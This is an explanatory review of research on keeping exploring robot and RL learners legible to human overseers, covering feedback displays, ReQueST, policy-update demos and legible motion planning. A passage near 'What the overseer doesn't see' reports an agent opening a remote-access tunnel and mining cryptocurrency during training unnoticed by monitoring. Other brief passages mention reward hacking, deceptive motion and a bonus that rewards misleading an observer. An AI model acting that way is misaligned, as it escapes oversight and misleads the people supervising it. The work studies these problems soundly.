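Other studies involve both exploration and live trainers but don't isolate the effect of one on the other. *GUIDE* (2024) reports that learners guided by 50 untrained people explored faster in the first 10 minutes than learners without guidance, so the faster exploration was a result of the feedback. In *Supervised autonomy for online learning in human-robot interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017), a robot whose teacher had full control over its actions learned faster and more safely than one taught by interactive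 reinforcement learning. But the two methods also treated rewards differently, so the improvement can't be attributed to the teacher's control over exploration alone.

Dennler (2026) compared ways of exploring in a setting where people express preferences among a robot's candidate motions. Its method chooses candidates that are informative for the learner and different enough for people to tell apart. The resulting motions matched the preferences of real and simulated users more closely than motions from existing methods did. However, people in such a study know they are comparing alternatives, so they don't have to work out why a learner has suddenly done something odd, as the Tetris trainer does.

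## Can a learner keep exploring while its overseer sees readable behaviour?

Exploration confuses an overseer only when it looks the same as the learner's ordinary behaviour, so a designer can keep the exploration and change what the overseer sees. The learner can practise out of sight, or get a judgement on an imagined action before taking it. It can also signal how unsure it is, or show its old and new policies side by side after an update. Deep COACH partly does this by displaying only the most likely action of a spread-out policy, but it never tries the other actions.

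### Practising out of sight

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which a robot trains on its own, then performs what it has learned for a person to score. The robot uses the scores to build a reward model, which predicts how the person would score other behaviour. It then trains to raise its predicted scores until the next performance. If the robot always performs its current best policy, the person never sees a random move, so any odd action is one the robot rates best.

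The weak point is the reward model, because private practice can find better ways to get a high predicted score but can't reveal that the prediction is wrong. The person can discover an error only at the next performance, and only for the behaviour that the model scored highest. If the model wrongly gives a good action a low score, the robot stops choosing it, and the person never gets a chance to object to the score.

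Private exploration can also do damage. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a standard learner to eat three apples in a simulated arena with no walls. It succeeded, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Someone who saw only the finished policy would not know about the falls, which were harmless in simulation but would have destroyed a real robot.

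### Asking before acting

A learner can also find out what a person thinks of an action without taking it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed a method for this, ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. It first learns a world model, which predicts the result of each action, and uses it to generate imaginary sequences of behaviour. The user labels each step good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns from the labels. The agent starts acting only when the user is satisfied with the reward model.

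ReQueST composes four kinds of sequence. The first maximises predicted reward, which exposes reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well without doing what the user wants. The second minimises predicted reward, so the user can check what the reward model classes as unsafe. The third maximises disagreement between several copies of the reward model, and the fourth is as different as possible from anything the user has already labelled.

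These queries let the learner explore in a way the user can read. In a navigation task, the early high-reward queries landed in a far corner, well past the goal. The example runs had shown rewards up and to the right, and the model predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. After the user labelled the corner "neutral", the high-reward queries moved to the goal.

The queries involve a legibility trade-off of their own. ReQueST picks the sequence τ that maximises

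J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful a label would be, p is how likely the sequence is under the world model, and λ sets how much realism counts. With λ at zero, the queries can be incomprehensible. With a high λ, they may be too ordinary to teach the model much. In a car-racing game, the queries were incomprehensible even at high values of λ, so Reddy and colleagues started each one from a real situation and made every step follow the world model.

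In the navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents trained by rival methods, which could get feedback only on states the agent had visited, failed 75% of the time. But the test suited ReQueST, because training started far from the trap and testing started near it, and the researchers wrote the world model by hand. When training and testing started in the same place, ReQueST did no better than the rival methods and sometimes worse. The users were also simulated. If the world model has to be learned, the learner needs experience, which Reddy and colleagues collected mostly by acting at random, and acting at random can itself be unsafe.

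Rahtz and colleagues got this experience from people instead. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying to stay away from the edge, and rating the imagined videos took another 10 hours. The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. Its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than the standard learner's, and all of these falls were contractors' mistakes. This approach works only where people can explore safely and recognise danger. It also helps if danger comes on gradually, which Rahtz and colleagues contrast with the case of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor.

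### Moving slowly when unsure

Another option is for the learner to explore openly and signal which moves are random. Suppose the earlier learner, with four actions and 20% random moves, turns on a light whenever it moves at random. If it makes a bad move with the light off, the trainer can be certain that the move is a mistake, rather than only 47% sure as before. The trainer learns nothing about the learner's beliefs from a bad move made with the light on. The learner can explore as much as before, but the trainer has to notice the light and remember what it means.

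Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, tested a related signal. People used rewards and punishments to teach a virtual dog commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The dog always acted on the task it considered most likely, but it moved more slowly when it was less sure of its next step:

T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5)))

Here T is the number of seconds per step and H is the entropy of the dog's beliefs about which move is best. A dog that is certain takes about 0.5 seconds. One that puts 90% on one move and 10% on another takes 0.7 seconds, and one that is evenly split between two moves takes 1.8 seconds. Greedy selection normally hides this difference in certainty.

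Sixty people each trained two dogs. The dog with varying speed learned in fewer steps than one that always moved fast, and in less time than one that always moved slowly, with no significant difference in how often training succeeded. People gave feedback on a larger share of its slow steps than of its fast ones, perhaps because they had more time to respond, as one participant suggested. Telling people what the speed meant led to more feedback, but the dogs learned about as well without the explanation. Of the people with a preference, 73% chose the constant-speed dog because they found it easier to predict or control.

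Peng and colleagues list the lack of exploratory actions as a limitation. Their study supports slowing down as a signal of uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether a trainer would read a slow, strange move as an experiment.

People may also misread the signal itself. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studied a learner that watches a person sort objects into bins and indicates where it expects each one to go. This feedback improved teachers' estimates of what the learner understood. But when a real robot indicated its guess by looking at a bin, some people thought it was just acknowledging them, unless the researchers had explained the gaze beforehand. The learner's wrong guesses do no harm here because the person does all the sorting.

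### Two bar charts above a Tetris board

More information about a learner can also distract its trainer. Li and colleagues had people train greedy TAMER learners to play Tetris over the internet, as often as they liked for a week. Of the 70 recruits, 51 provided usable data. Some saw only the game, while others also saw a bar chart above the board, showing either how uncertain the learner was about each placement or how many lines it had cleared in each game.

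The feedback figures below come from the study's first report, *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013). The p-values compare each display with no display.

| Display | People | Feedback given | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | 926.5 |
| Performance | 16 | 165% more (p = 0.03) | 1,241.8 (p = 0.27) |
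| Uncertainty | 19 | 390% more (p = 0.02) | 645.1 (p = 0.24) |

People gave more feedback with either display. According to both reports' abstracts, only the performance display improved the learner's play, but neither difference in lines cleared was statistically significant, even in one-tailed tests. Two-tailed tests would have given p-values of about 0.5. The study is fairly good evidence that the displays changed how much feedback people gave, but only weak evidence that they affected what the learners learned.

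Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a management saying, "you get what you measure". People tried to improve whichever measure they saw, by raising the score or lowering the uncertainty. The way the chart measured uncertainty makes this explanation plausible. It compared the current board with the three most similar boards that had already received feedback, and the bar was taller when those boards were less similar. Any feedback, even wrong feedback, would therefore shrink the bar.

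Li and colleagues tested the idea by taking the records of people who had seen no chart and adding random feedback to some of the moves they had left unrated. When 25% of these moves received random feedback, the learners performed about as poorly as those in the uncertainty group and were, on average, about as uncertain. After the first 400 moves, however, adding it to 50% matched that group's uncertainty better. Careless feedback could therefore account for the result, but the simulation does not show that people gave it.

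A better measure of uncertainty might avoid the problem. The virtual dog's uncertainty depended on what the feedback implied about the task, so contradictory signals would tend to keep it high. A trainer pressing buttons at random would therefore find it harder to speed up the dog than to shrink Li's bars.

### Showing what an update changed

Feedback sometimes makes a learner worse, but people tend to assume it has helped. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, compared four ways of telling people about an update, using data from 280 of the 308 people they recruited. In each of five rounds, participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, then corrected its moves. The program then proposed whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections so far.

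One group of 69 people only read a notice that the agent had changed, and the new policy took over automatically. Three other groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. They watched them on the board they had just corrected (62 people), a random board (76), or the board where the two policies' scores differed most (73). The researchers had warned these three groups that an update could make the agent worse.

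People who saw the high-contrast board were the best at picking the policy that scored higher on average across 18 boards. The gap was largest when the update had done harm. In those cases they chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. The reported test statistic matches 56 correct choices out of 77 and 29 out of 69. If the choices are independent, the true gap is probably between 15 and 46 percentage points, and even 15 points would be a useful improvement.

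The corrected board is misleading because the program chose the new policy to fit corrections made largely on that board. In the group that accepted every update, 74% of updates improved the score on the corrected board, but only 65% improved the average across all boards. People who saw the corrected board were better at judging whether the agent had improved there, and they rated the demonstration higher for showing the effect of their feedback. So an overseer's satisfaction with a demonstration is a poor guide to whether it helps them judge the learner.

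Solomon and colleagues could find the high-contrast board because they knew the exact score for every outcome. A system with that information could compare the policies without a person's judgement. When the person's judgement is the only measure of success, a designer would have to look instead for boards where the two policies behave differently. This experiment did not test that approach.

The demonstration with the greatest contrast can also mislead. Suppose an update gains half a point on each of 17 boards and loses five points on the eighteenth. The update is better on average, but the high-contrast demonstration shows the one board where it does worse. An overseer who cares about average performance would wrongly reject the update, though one worried about rare disasters would want to see that board.

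### What the overseer doesn't see

An overseer who sees only selected runs is judging the selection as well as the learner. Suppose a policy fails in 5% of its runs. An overseer who watches ten runs picked at random has a 40% chance of seeing at least one failure, and would need to watch 59 to raise that chance to 95%. If the system makes 20 runs and shows only the best, the overseer will almost never see a failure.

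Choosing which behaviour to show can help overseers more than random selection, depending on the rule used. High-contrast boards helped people more than random ones did. ReQueST makes errors easier to find by deliberately picking behaviour that its reward model may have misjudged, whereas a highlight reel hides them. But a board chosen to show where two policies differ may not reveal a mistake they share, such as walking through lava in the same place.

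Choosing which behaviour to demonstrate cannot undo harm that a learner has already done in private. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes how ROME, an AI agent developed by Alibaba, opened a remote-access tunnel during training and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. Training monitoring missed this activity, which was discovered only through firewall alerts.

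Developers can have software check the exploration itself. The system in *AgentOmnia* (2026) analyses training runs for signs of reward hacking. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes auditing throughout training, along with a separate "hack agent" that searches the practice environments for ways to cheat. The developers kept closing the loopholes it found until it could find no more. Checking for harm is easier than training in one respect, because the checker doesn't need to know, as a trainer does, whether an odd move was a mistake or an experiment. Diverting processors to mine cryptocurrency, for example, is harmful either way.

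## How do robots move so that people can read their intentions?

A robot's movements can inform an overseer without lights, charts or side-by-side demonstrations, because people already infer intentions from the way others move. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) turned this inference into a formula that a robot can use to plan its path. Unlike most learners, their robot already knows which object it will reach for, and only has to make this clear to a person early in the movement.

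### Knowing the goal or guessing it

Predictable motion suits an observer who already knows the robot's goal. Someone who has asked for the green cup, for example, expects the robot to reach straight for it. But a person clearing the same table who didn't hear the request needs to see early which cup to leave alone, so legible motion, such as a reach that swings away from the wrong cup, suits them better.

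Dragan and Srinivasa connect predictability to inferring actions from a goal, and legibility to inferring a goal from actions. If you know someone wants coffee, you expect them to pour beans into a grinder, and if you see them pouring the beans, you guess that they want coffee. Both inferences rely on the assumption that people pursue their goals efficiently, which psychologists call the principle of rational action.

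To use this principle, the robot needs a cost function, C, which assigns lower numbers to paths the observer considers more efficient. Path length is the simplest choice. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost.

### The observer model

In Dragan and colleagues' observer model, the watcher considers each possible goal and works out how much of a detour the robot has made if that is where it is going:

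extra cost of G = C(path so far) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)

Here S is the starting point, Q is the hand's current position, and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching goal G from a given point. The probability of a goal falls exponentially with its extra cost:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × e^(−extra cost of G)

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the hand moved. The sign ∝ means the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

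In this example, a robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for an object at (1, 4), while a second object sits at (−1, 4). The cost function is path length, and the observer initially thinks both objects are equally likely to be the goal. Each path in the table runs straight from the start to the point shown, then straight to the goal.

| Path passes through | Total length | Extra cost, right goal | Extra cost, left goal | Probability of right goal at that point | Legibility score |
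|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), straight | 4.12 | 0 | 0.44 | 61% | 0.58 |
| (1.5, 2), bowed | 4.56 | 0.44 | 1.58 | 76% | 0.64 |
| (10, 2), a huge detour | 19.42 | 15.29 | 17.26 | 88% | 0.80 |

Halfway along the straight path, the hand has wasted nothing if it is heading for the right-hand goal and 0.44 units if it is heading for the left-hand one. Since e^(−0.44) is about 0.64, the odds of right to left are 1 to 0.64, which gives the right-hand goal a probability of 61%. The bowed path raises this to 76% but is about 11% longer.

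These percentages depend on the scale of the costs. Doubling every cost would raise 61% to 71% and 76% to 91%, so choosing the scale means deciding how strictly the observer expects efficiency.

The legibility score in the last column covers the whole path:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The score is the average probability that the observer gives to the robot's real goal, G*, weighted by f(t). This weight is usually T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so early moments count most. The table assumes that the hand moves at a constant speed.

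To find a legible path, the robot's planner starts with the most predictable one and repeatedly bends it in the direction that raises the legibility score. This optimisation produces exaggeration, a standard technique in animation, even though Dragan and Srinivasa did not program it in. The planner exaggerates more when the goals are close together. If there are three goals in a row, however, its path to the middle one is straight, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbour. Legible paths can be longer than predictable ones, and they may also take the hand closer to an obstacle than the observer expects.

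### Why more exaggeration is not always clearer

The detour through (10, 2) has the highest score in the table, although it is almost five times as long as the straight path and people wouldn't find it clear. The score is misleading because the model compares the goals only with one another. The cost of the path so far is the same for both goals, so it cancels out and only the difference between their extra costs affects the score. A real observer might conclude that the robot was broken or going somewhere else, but the model doesn't include these possibilities.

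When the cost is path length, the probability at this height levels off at about 88% as the hand goes further right. Dragan and Srinivasa instead used a cost based on the square of the hand's speed. They proved that in a scene with two goals, the planner can then always raise the score by exaggerating more, so the path can become arbitrarily unpredictable.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, dealt with this by adding a limit they call a trust region. The planner maximises legibility only among paths whose cost is at most β. In the example, a limit of 4.6 would allow the bowed path and exclude the huge detour. The limit keeps the planner away from paths for which the observer model is badly wrong, but it doesn't make the model more realistic. Designers have to find a suitable value by testing it on people.

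### What people understood

The first experiment tested whether predictability and legibility conflict. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for one of two nearby objects. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

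On average, people rated the predictable path 0.8 points closer to their expectations than the legible one. They recognised the goal better from the legible path, averaging 6.75 on a score that rewards early correct guesses, compared with 5.73 for the predictable path. Guessing at a random moment would score 2.5 on average. Both differences were statistically significant but small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

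The predictability result did not hold for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, each gave a different answer or a different reason. One thought HERB's big hand would knock over the other object if it moved in a straight line. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. A cost function that fits a dot or a human arm may therefore not fit a robot, and different observers may need different cost functions.

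The second experiment varied the limit β and collected answers from 297 people who watched videos of the dot. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable path. Average legibility peaked at 40 but, contrary to the researchers' expectation, did not fall significantly even at 320. Most people who saw the most exaggerated path guessed either very early or only near the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement was confusing.

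Dragan and Srinivasa therefore stopped the video halfway for another 90 people and asked them to guess where the dot was going. Accuracy and confidence were higher at a limit of 40 than at either extreme. At 320, people were much more inclined to believe the dot was going for neither object (p < 0.001), a possibility the model leaves out.

These experiments measured people's guesses about videos, not benefits to people working with robots. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also tested a physical task that people and a robot did together, and found that predictable and legible motion improved performance and made the collaboration more fluent, trusting and comfortable.

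### Clutter, viewpoint and other people's goals

Most early tests used two or three well-spaced objects. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch real Baxter robots, which are two-armed humanoids, reach for one of either 5 objects in a row or 20 objects crowded together. The robots stopped partway and the participants guessed the target. Guesses were much less accurate in the clutter with both planners tested (p < 0.0001). A new planner that steers the hand away from objects other than the target did better in clutter than an established legible planner, but no better with the five objects. Many participants said sharp turns confused them and wanted smoother or straighter movements.

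The cluttered table had four times as many objects and a messier arrangement, so the study can't show how much each difference contributed. Either way, when the target has neighbours on every side, the robot can't exaggerate its motion in any direction without pointing at one of them, which makes the target harder for an overseer to identify.

Viewpoint matters too, because a curve that is obvious from above may be invisible from the side. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten formulas for legibility with the guesses of 640 people watching a robot arm. The correlations were only around 0.5 in size. They were negative for formulas taken from reinforcement-learning rewards, because those formulas also penalised longer paths, while people guessed better after seeing more of a movement. One formula did much better than the rest,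 but it calculates its score from human guesses, so using it takes as much work as asking people.

In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated movements from one of three angles. How often they guessed correctly depended on the angle, which most of the formulas leave out. Dragan and colleagues' formula also ranked the two movements in the wrong order. This was a single comparison, and Wallkotter and colleagues had not tuned any of the formulas to the task, but it shows that a high calculated score doesn't guarantee that people will understand a movement.

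*Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) describes a route planner for a restaurant robot that takes the observer's field of view into account. In simulation, the robot had to bring an item to one of two people, and 132 viewers watched videos of the first, second or third quarter of its route and guessed which person it was heading for. Viewers guessed correctly significantly more often with the legible planner than with an ordinary one in the first two quarters (p < 0.0001 for each), but not in the third (p = 0.53), by which time the ordinary route was also easy to read. The legible planner could also make the robot zigzag to keep its route from looking like one to the wrong person.

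A person walking towards a robot in a corridor mainly needs to know which side it will pass on, and may not need to know its destination. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares robots that make their passing side clear with robots that make their destination clear.

### Planners with a dial

Exaggerating a motion wastes time when the goal is already obvious, and newer planners can adjust how much they exaggerate. Several are diffusion models, which learn from example paths how to turn random noise into a path by removing the noise in steps.

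*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a motion planner with a setting that runs from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible). The researchers generated many curved paths to each goal, ranked them by a legibility formula and trained the planner to produce a path of any requested rank. In simulated reaching tasks, the calculated legibility changed smoothly with the setting. At the highest setting, the planner matched Legibility Diffuser, an earlier planner designed to maximize legibility.

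Shi and colleagues suggest that a robot facing an adversary might benefit from deliberate ambiguity. Dragan's thesis extends the mathematics of legibility to deception. A robot that can calculate which path makes its goal clear can use the same calculation to choose a misleading path.

Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) automated the choice between legible and efficient motion in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*. Their planner draws an ellipse around the region between the robot and its goal. It switches to a legible style if another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, and to an efficient style otherwise. They trained the legible style on the most legible fifth of 200 demonstrations and the efficient style on the most efficient fifth, without retraining the original planner.

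The table gives results for a simulated robot driving to one of two goals. "Separation" measures how far the robot stays from the wrong goal, with more weight on early moments. Both measures are scaled to the range in the demonstrations, so values below 0 or above 1 are outside that range.

| Planner | Separation, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Separation, clear scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
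|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diffusion planner | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.06 | −0.07 |
| Style-switching planner | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

The style-switching planner gave up efficiency only where the goal was ambiguous, and all the planners reached their goals in more than 98% of runs. However, neither this study nor Shi's tested whether people understood the motion. Separation is an especially weak substitute for asking people, since the detour through (10, 2) would score very well on it. The results show that a planner can control how far the robot swings out, but they don't yet show that the planner can detect when an observer needs the wider motion.

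### Does legible motion improve people's corrections?

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether legible motion helps overseers stop a robot's mistakes early and leave its correct actions alone, and found no detectable improvement in either. One would expect legible motion to help with both, because it lets an overseer see early where the robot is going.

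Sixty people each supervised a robot arm as it placed 64 coloured shapes, one at a time, into holes of matching colours. When they thought the arm was going wrong, they could push it by hand towards the right hole. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, the robot followed a script and everyone received the maximum payment.

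The study varied the robot's competence and its type of motion, with ten people in each of the six combinations. The competent robot planned to put the shape in the right hole in 75% of trials, and the incompetent one in 25%. Half of the planned failures ended in a hole of the wrong colour, and the other half missed the holes and landed near the correct one. The motion was predictable, legible or illegible, and the illegible paths first headed towards holes the robot did not plan to use.

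Wang and colleagues expected legible motion to lead to earlier corrections and better judgements about whether a correction was needed, but it made little difference to the average timings.

| Motion | Competent robot: time of correction | Path remaining | Incompetent robot: time of correction | Path remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 13.5 s | 14% | 14.3 s | 5% |
| Legible | 13.6 s | 16% | 14.8 s | 4% |

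Legible motion may have shown no benefit because people generally waited to intervene until the arm had almost arrived. Legible motion reveals the goal early, but by the last tenth of the path any motion makes the goal fairly clear, as it did in the third quarter of the restaurant robot's route. Half of the failures were also near misses, and exaggerated motion that helps an observer tell one hole from another doesn't show that the robot will miss the correct hole by a few centimetres. The participants had little reason to hurry, since a late push could still put the shape in the right place. Legible motion might help more where a mistake does damage before the movement ends.

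Competence mattered more than legibility. People corrected the competent robot earlier, whether the motion was predictable or legible. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the competent robot to a higher standard and gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Their statistical tests treated all 1,950 corrections as independent, although they came from only 60 people, so the very small p-values overstate the evidence for the timing difference.

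The researchers also report that people failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robots' planned failures but only 2.8% of the competent robots', and that they needlessly corrected 2.0% of the incompetent robots' planned successes and 9.8% of the competent robots'. These rates don't match the number of corrections. The incompetent robots planned 1,440 failures and 480 successes, so the rates imply about 1,290 corrections, but participants made 1,411. For the competent robots, the rates imply about 610 corrections, but participants made 539.

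The most likely explanation is that the paper swapped two measures. The numbers fit much better if 11.3% and 2.8% are the shares of uncorrected trials that were failures. The 4.1% and 7.1% that the paper reports for that measure would then be the shares of failures that people missed. People would therefore have missed a larger share of the competent robot's failures, which is what Wang and colleagues originally predicted and the opposite of what they concluded. People would also have needlessly corrected about 6% of planned successes with either robot.

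The mix-up would matter to a learner that treats the absence of a correction as approval. Wang and colleagues advise designers to rely less on missing corrections when the robot is competent. If the measures were switched, a missing correction was better evidence of success when the robot was competent, because only 2.8% of that robot's uncorrected trials were failures. The mix-up would not change the finding about legibility, which had no significant effect on any of these measures. But the study had only 20 people for each kind of motion, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

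Legible motion may even have made the effort behind people's corrections harder to interpret. Many learning methods assume that a person who pushes harder is giving a more precise correction. For the incompetent robot, the correlation between effort and precision was 0.18 with predictable motion and 0.01 with legible motion (p = 0.0075). But this is one of eleven comparisons the researchers list, and it would not remain significant after correcting for all eleven.

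Wang and colleagues recommend more exploration for incompetent robots and less for competent ones, because people tolerated more deviation from the incompetent robot. None of their robots explored or learned, so this recommendation is untested. If people tolerate more deviation from an incompetent learner, they may also be slower to correct its real mistakes.

The results also complicate a proposal in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) to estimate what people expect of a robot from demonstrations and from the movements they choose to correct. Motion that nobody interrupts would count as closer to what people expect. But if people's readiness to step in depends on how good they think the robot is, they could let a movement continue because they expect little of the robot, rather than because it matches the path they expected.

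### A learner may have no settled goal to reveal

The robots in these studies have a definite target for each movement, even if it is the wrong one, but a learner may still be working out what its target should be. Suppose the hand in the two-goal example belongs to a learner that gives the right-hand object a 55% chance of being the one its trainer wants. If it takes the bowed path, the observer will be 76% sure halfway along that it is heading for the right-hand object. The observer will be right about the learner's current choice but won't be able to tell how close the decision was. Someone who takes the bowed path as a sign of confidence may not think to offer guidance. A greedy learner hides its doubts in the same way, and exaggerating the movement strengthens the false impression.

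Revealing a provisional guess can still be useful. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person steers a robot arm while the robot infers the intended goal and helps to reach it. The robot exaggerates its movement towards the inferred goal so that the person can see whether it has understood and, if it has, stop steering. This reduced people's effort by 27% but lengthened the average task from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. The person already knows the right goal and can correct a wrong guess immediately. Seeing the guess clearly is less useful to an overseer who is unsure what the learner should do.

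Random exploration causes a different problem, because the observer model assumes that every movement is a reasonably efficient step towards one of the listed goals. If a learner heading for the left-hand object tries a random swing to the right, the model will treat the swing as evidence for the right-hand object, and a person may do the same. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that a robot move more predictably as its uncertainty increases, use separate cues to show what it will do next, and yield or ask for clarification if its motion can't resolve the ambiguity. A learner that followed this advice would stop exaggerating its movements when unsure and signal its uncertainty in another way, as the virtual dog did by slowing down.

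## What does it cost to build legibility into a learned policy?

A robot arm that swings wide to show which object it is reaching for already has a goal and a formula for scoring each path, so its designers can calculate how much longer the legible path is. A reinforcement learner develops its behaviour from rewards, so its designers must choose whether to add legibility to the reward during training, adjust the policy after training, or train the agent to behave as a person expects. Any of these can make the agent slower or less successful at its task. Legibility may also narrow the range of actions the learner tries during training. Researchers have often measured the loss of efficiency, but none of the studies below measured the loss of exploration. Legibility helps only if the designers' model of the observer is roughly right.

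### A bonus for reducing doubt

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Improvement and Evaluation of the Policy Legibility in Reinforcement Learning*, changed the reward. Their agent heads for one of six exits from a maze, and a simulated observer who doesn't know which one updates its beliefs after every move, much like the observer model for robot motion. The agent's new reward is

R_L = R + β × (H before the move − H after the move)

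where R is the ordinary reward, H is the entropy of the observer's beliefs about the goal, and β sets how much legibility counts. The drop in entropy is the move's information gain.

Suppose there are two exits and the observer thinks both equally likely, which is an entropy of 1 bit. A detour that shifts the observer to 80/20 lowers the entropy by 0.28 bits, to 0.72. If the detour reduces ordinary reward by 0.2, it is worth taking at β = 1, because the bonus of 0.28 exceeds the lost reward. At β = 0.5 the bonus is only 0.14, so the agent does better to go straight. The two options break even at a β of about 0.72.

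These figures use base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms the same gain is 0.19, and the detour would not be worth taking even at β = 1. Liu and colleagues don't state which base they used, and a value of β means little unless the base is also given.

The bonus also depends on how the learner weighs later rewards. Over a whole run, the gains add up to the total drop in the observer's uncertainty. If later rewards count in full, an agent that reveals its goal at step 20 therefore receives the same total as one that reveals it at step 2. Discounting makes early disclosure more valuable. If each step's delay reduces a reward by 5%, one bit of information is worth 0.90 at step 2 and 0.36 at step 20.

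### Certainty about the wrong exit

The formula rewards the agent for making the observer more certain, even about the wrong goal. A move that shifts the observer from 50/50 to 20/80, favouring the wrong exit, earns the same 0.28 as one that shifts it to 80/20. The agent loses this bonus when the observer's false confidence fades, but discounting makes the later loss smaller than the earlier gain. The ordinary reward still favours the correct exit, so the agent should get there in the end, but it may mislead the observer on the way.

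In the demonstration by Liu and colleagues, the observer without the bonus was likely to expect exit B at steps 7 to 9 and recognised the real goal, exit F, only at step 11. With the bonus, the observer recognised it at step 8. The demonstration covers a single pair of routes, and Liu and colleagues report neither the reward nor the path length for either, so it is unknown whether recognition three steps earlier meant a lower reward or a longer path.

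A follow-up, *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), closes the gap by replacing entropy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the observer's beliefs with the true goal. As printed, the formula is infinite whenever the observer has any doubt, because it divides by the probability of the wrong goals, which is zero. With the two distributions swapped, it becomes minus the logarithm of the observer's belief in the true goal. On that reading, a move that raises this belief from 50% to 80% earns 0.68 bits, and one that lowers it from 50% to 20% loses 1.32.

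A legibility bonus can also lead an agent to go round in circles collecting it. The follow-up shows mathematically that this can't happen if later rewards count in full and the observer's belief depends only on where the agent is. Observers who accumulate evidence don't meet the second condition. In an example from *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), the observer can see the agent only in certain cells of a maze. The agent returns to one of these cells several times before going to its goal, because each appearance makes the observer more confident.

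### Adjusting the policy after training

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy regularization for legible behavior*, left training alone. Their agent has several finished policies, one for each thing it might pursue, and the observer tries to guess which one it is using. The agent adjusts its estimate of each action's value:

Q_leg = Q + α × log P

Here P is the probability the observer would assign to the agent's actual policy after seeing the action. The logarithm is zero if the observer would be certain of that policy and becomes more negative as P falls.

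Suppose an agent that collects red cells estimates a value of 5.0 for going straight and 4.8 for swerving. Going straight would leave the observer 50% sure that its target is red, and swerving would leave the observer 75% sure. At α = 1 the adjusted values are 4.31 and 4.51, so the agent swerves. At α = 0.1 they are 4.93 and 4.77, so it goes straight.

The method works only if the observer expects the agent to act imperfectly at times. An observer who assumed that every policy always takes its top-rated action would rule out the agent's own policy as soon as the agent departed from it, so no detour could make that observer more confident in the right answer.

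Persiani and Hellström tested the method in simulated tunnels scattered with obstacles and patches of four colours. The agent earned a point for each cell of its own colour. If it hit an obstacle, it lost ten points and the run ended.

| α | Share of available reward collected | Runs ending in a crash | Observer's average belief in the right policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 5% | 36% |
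| 0.5 | 76% | 4% | 44% |
| 1 | 76% | 5% | 48% |
| 2 | 77% | 8% | 48% |
| 5 | 75% | 13% | 51% |

With four colours, guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the ordinary agent was barely legible to this observer, who judged each action by itself. Most of the improvement had occurred by α = 1. Raising α to 5 added only three percentage points and more than doubled the crashes.

Persiani and Hellström conclude that the agent loses noticeably only when the weight α is high. That is fair for the reward collected, but crashes rose from 1% to 5% even at the smallest weight they tried. A designer who looked only at average reward would miss this more serious problem.

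Part of the trouble may be that the adjustment accounts for only one step at a time. Q is estimated as if the agent will return to its original policy after the current action, but the agent will adjust the next action too. It therefore underestimates how much reward it will lose through a series of detours. At high values of α, it sometimes avoided other colours so strongly that it missed its own colour, even with no obstacle in the way.

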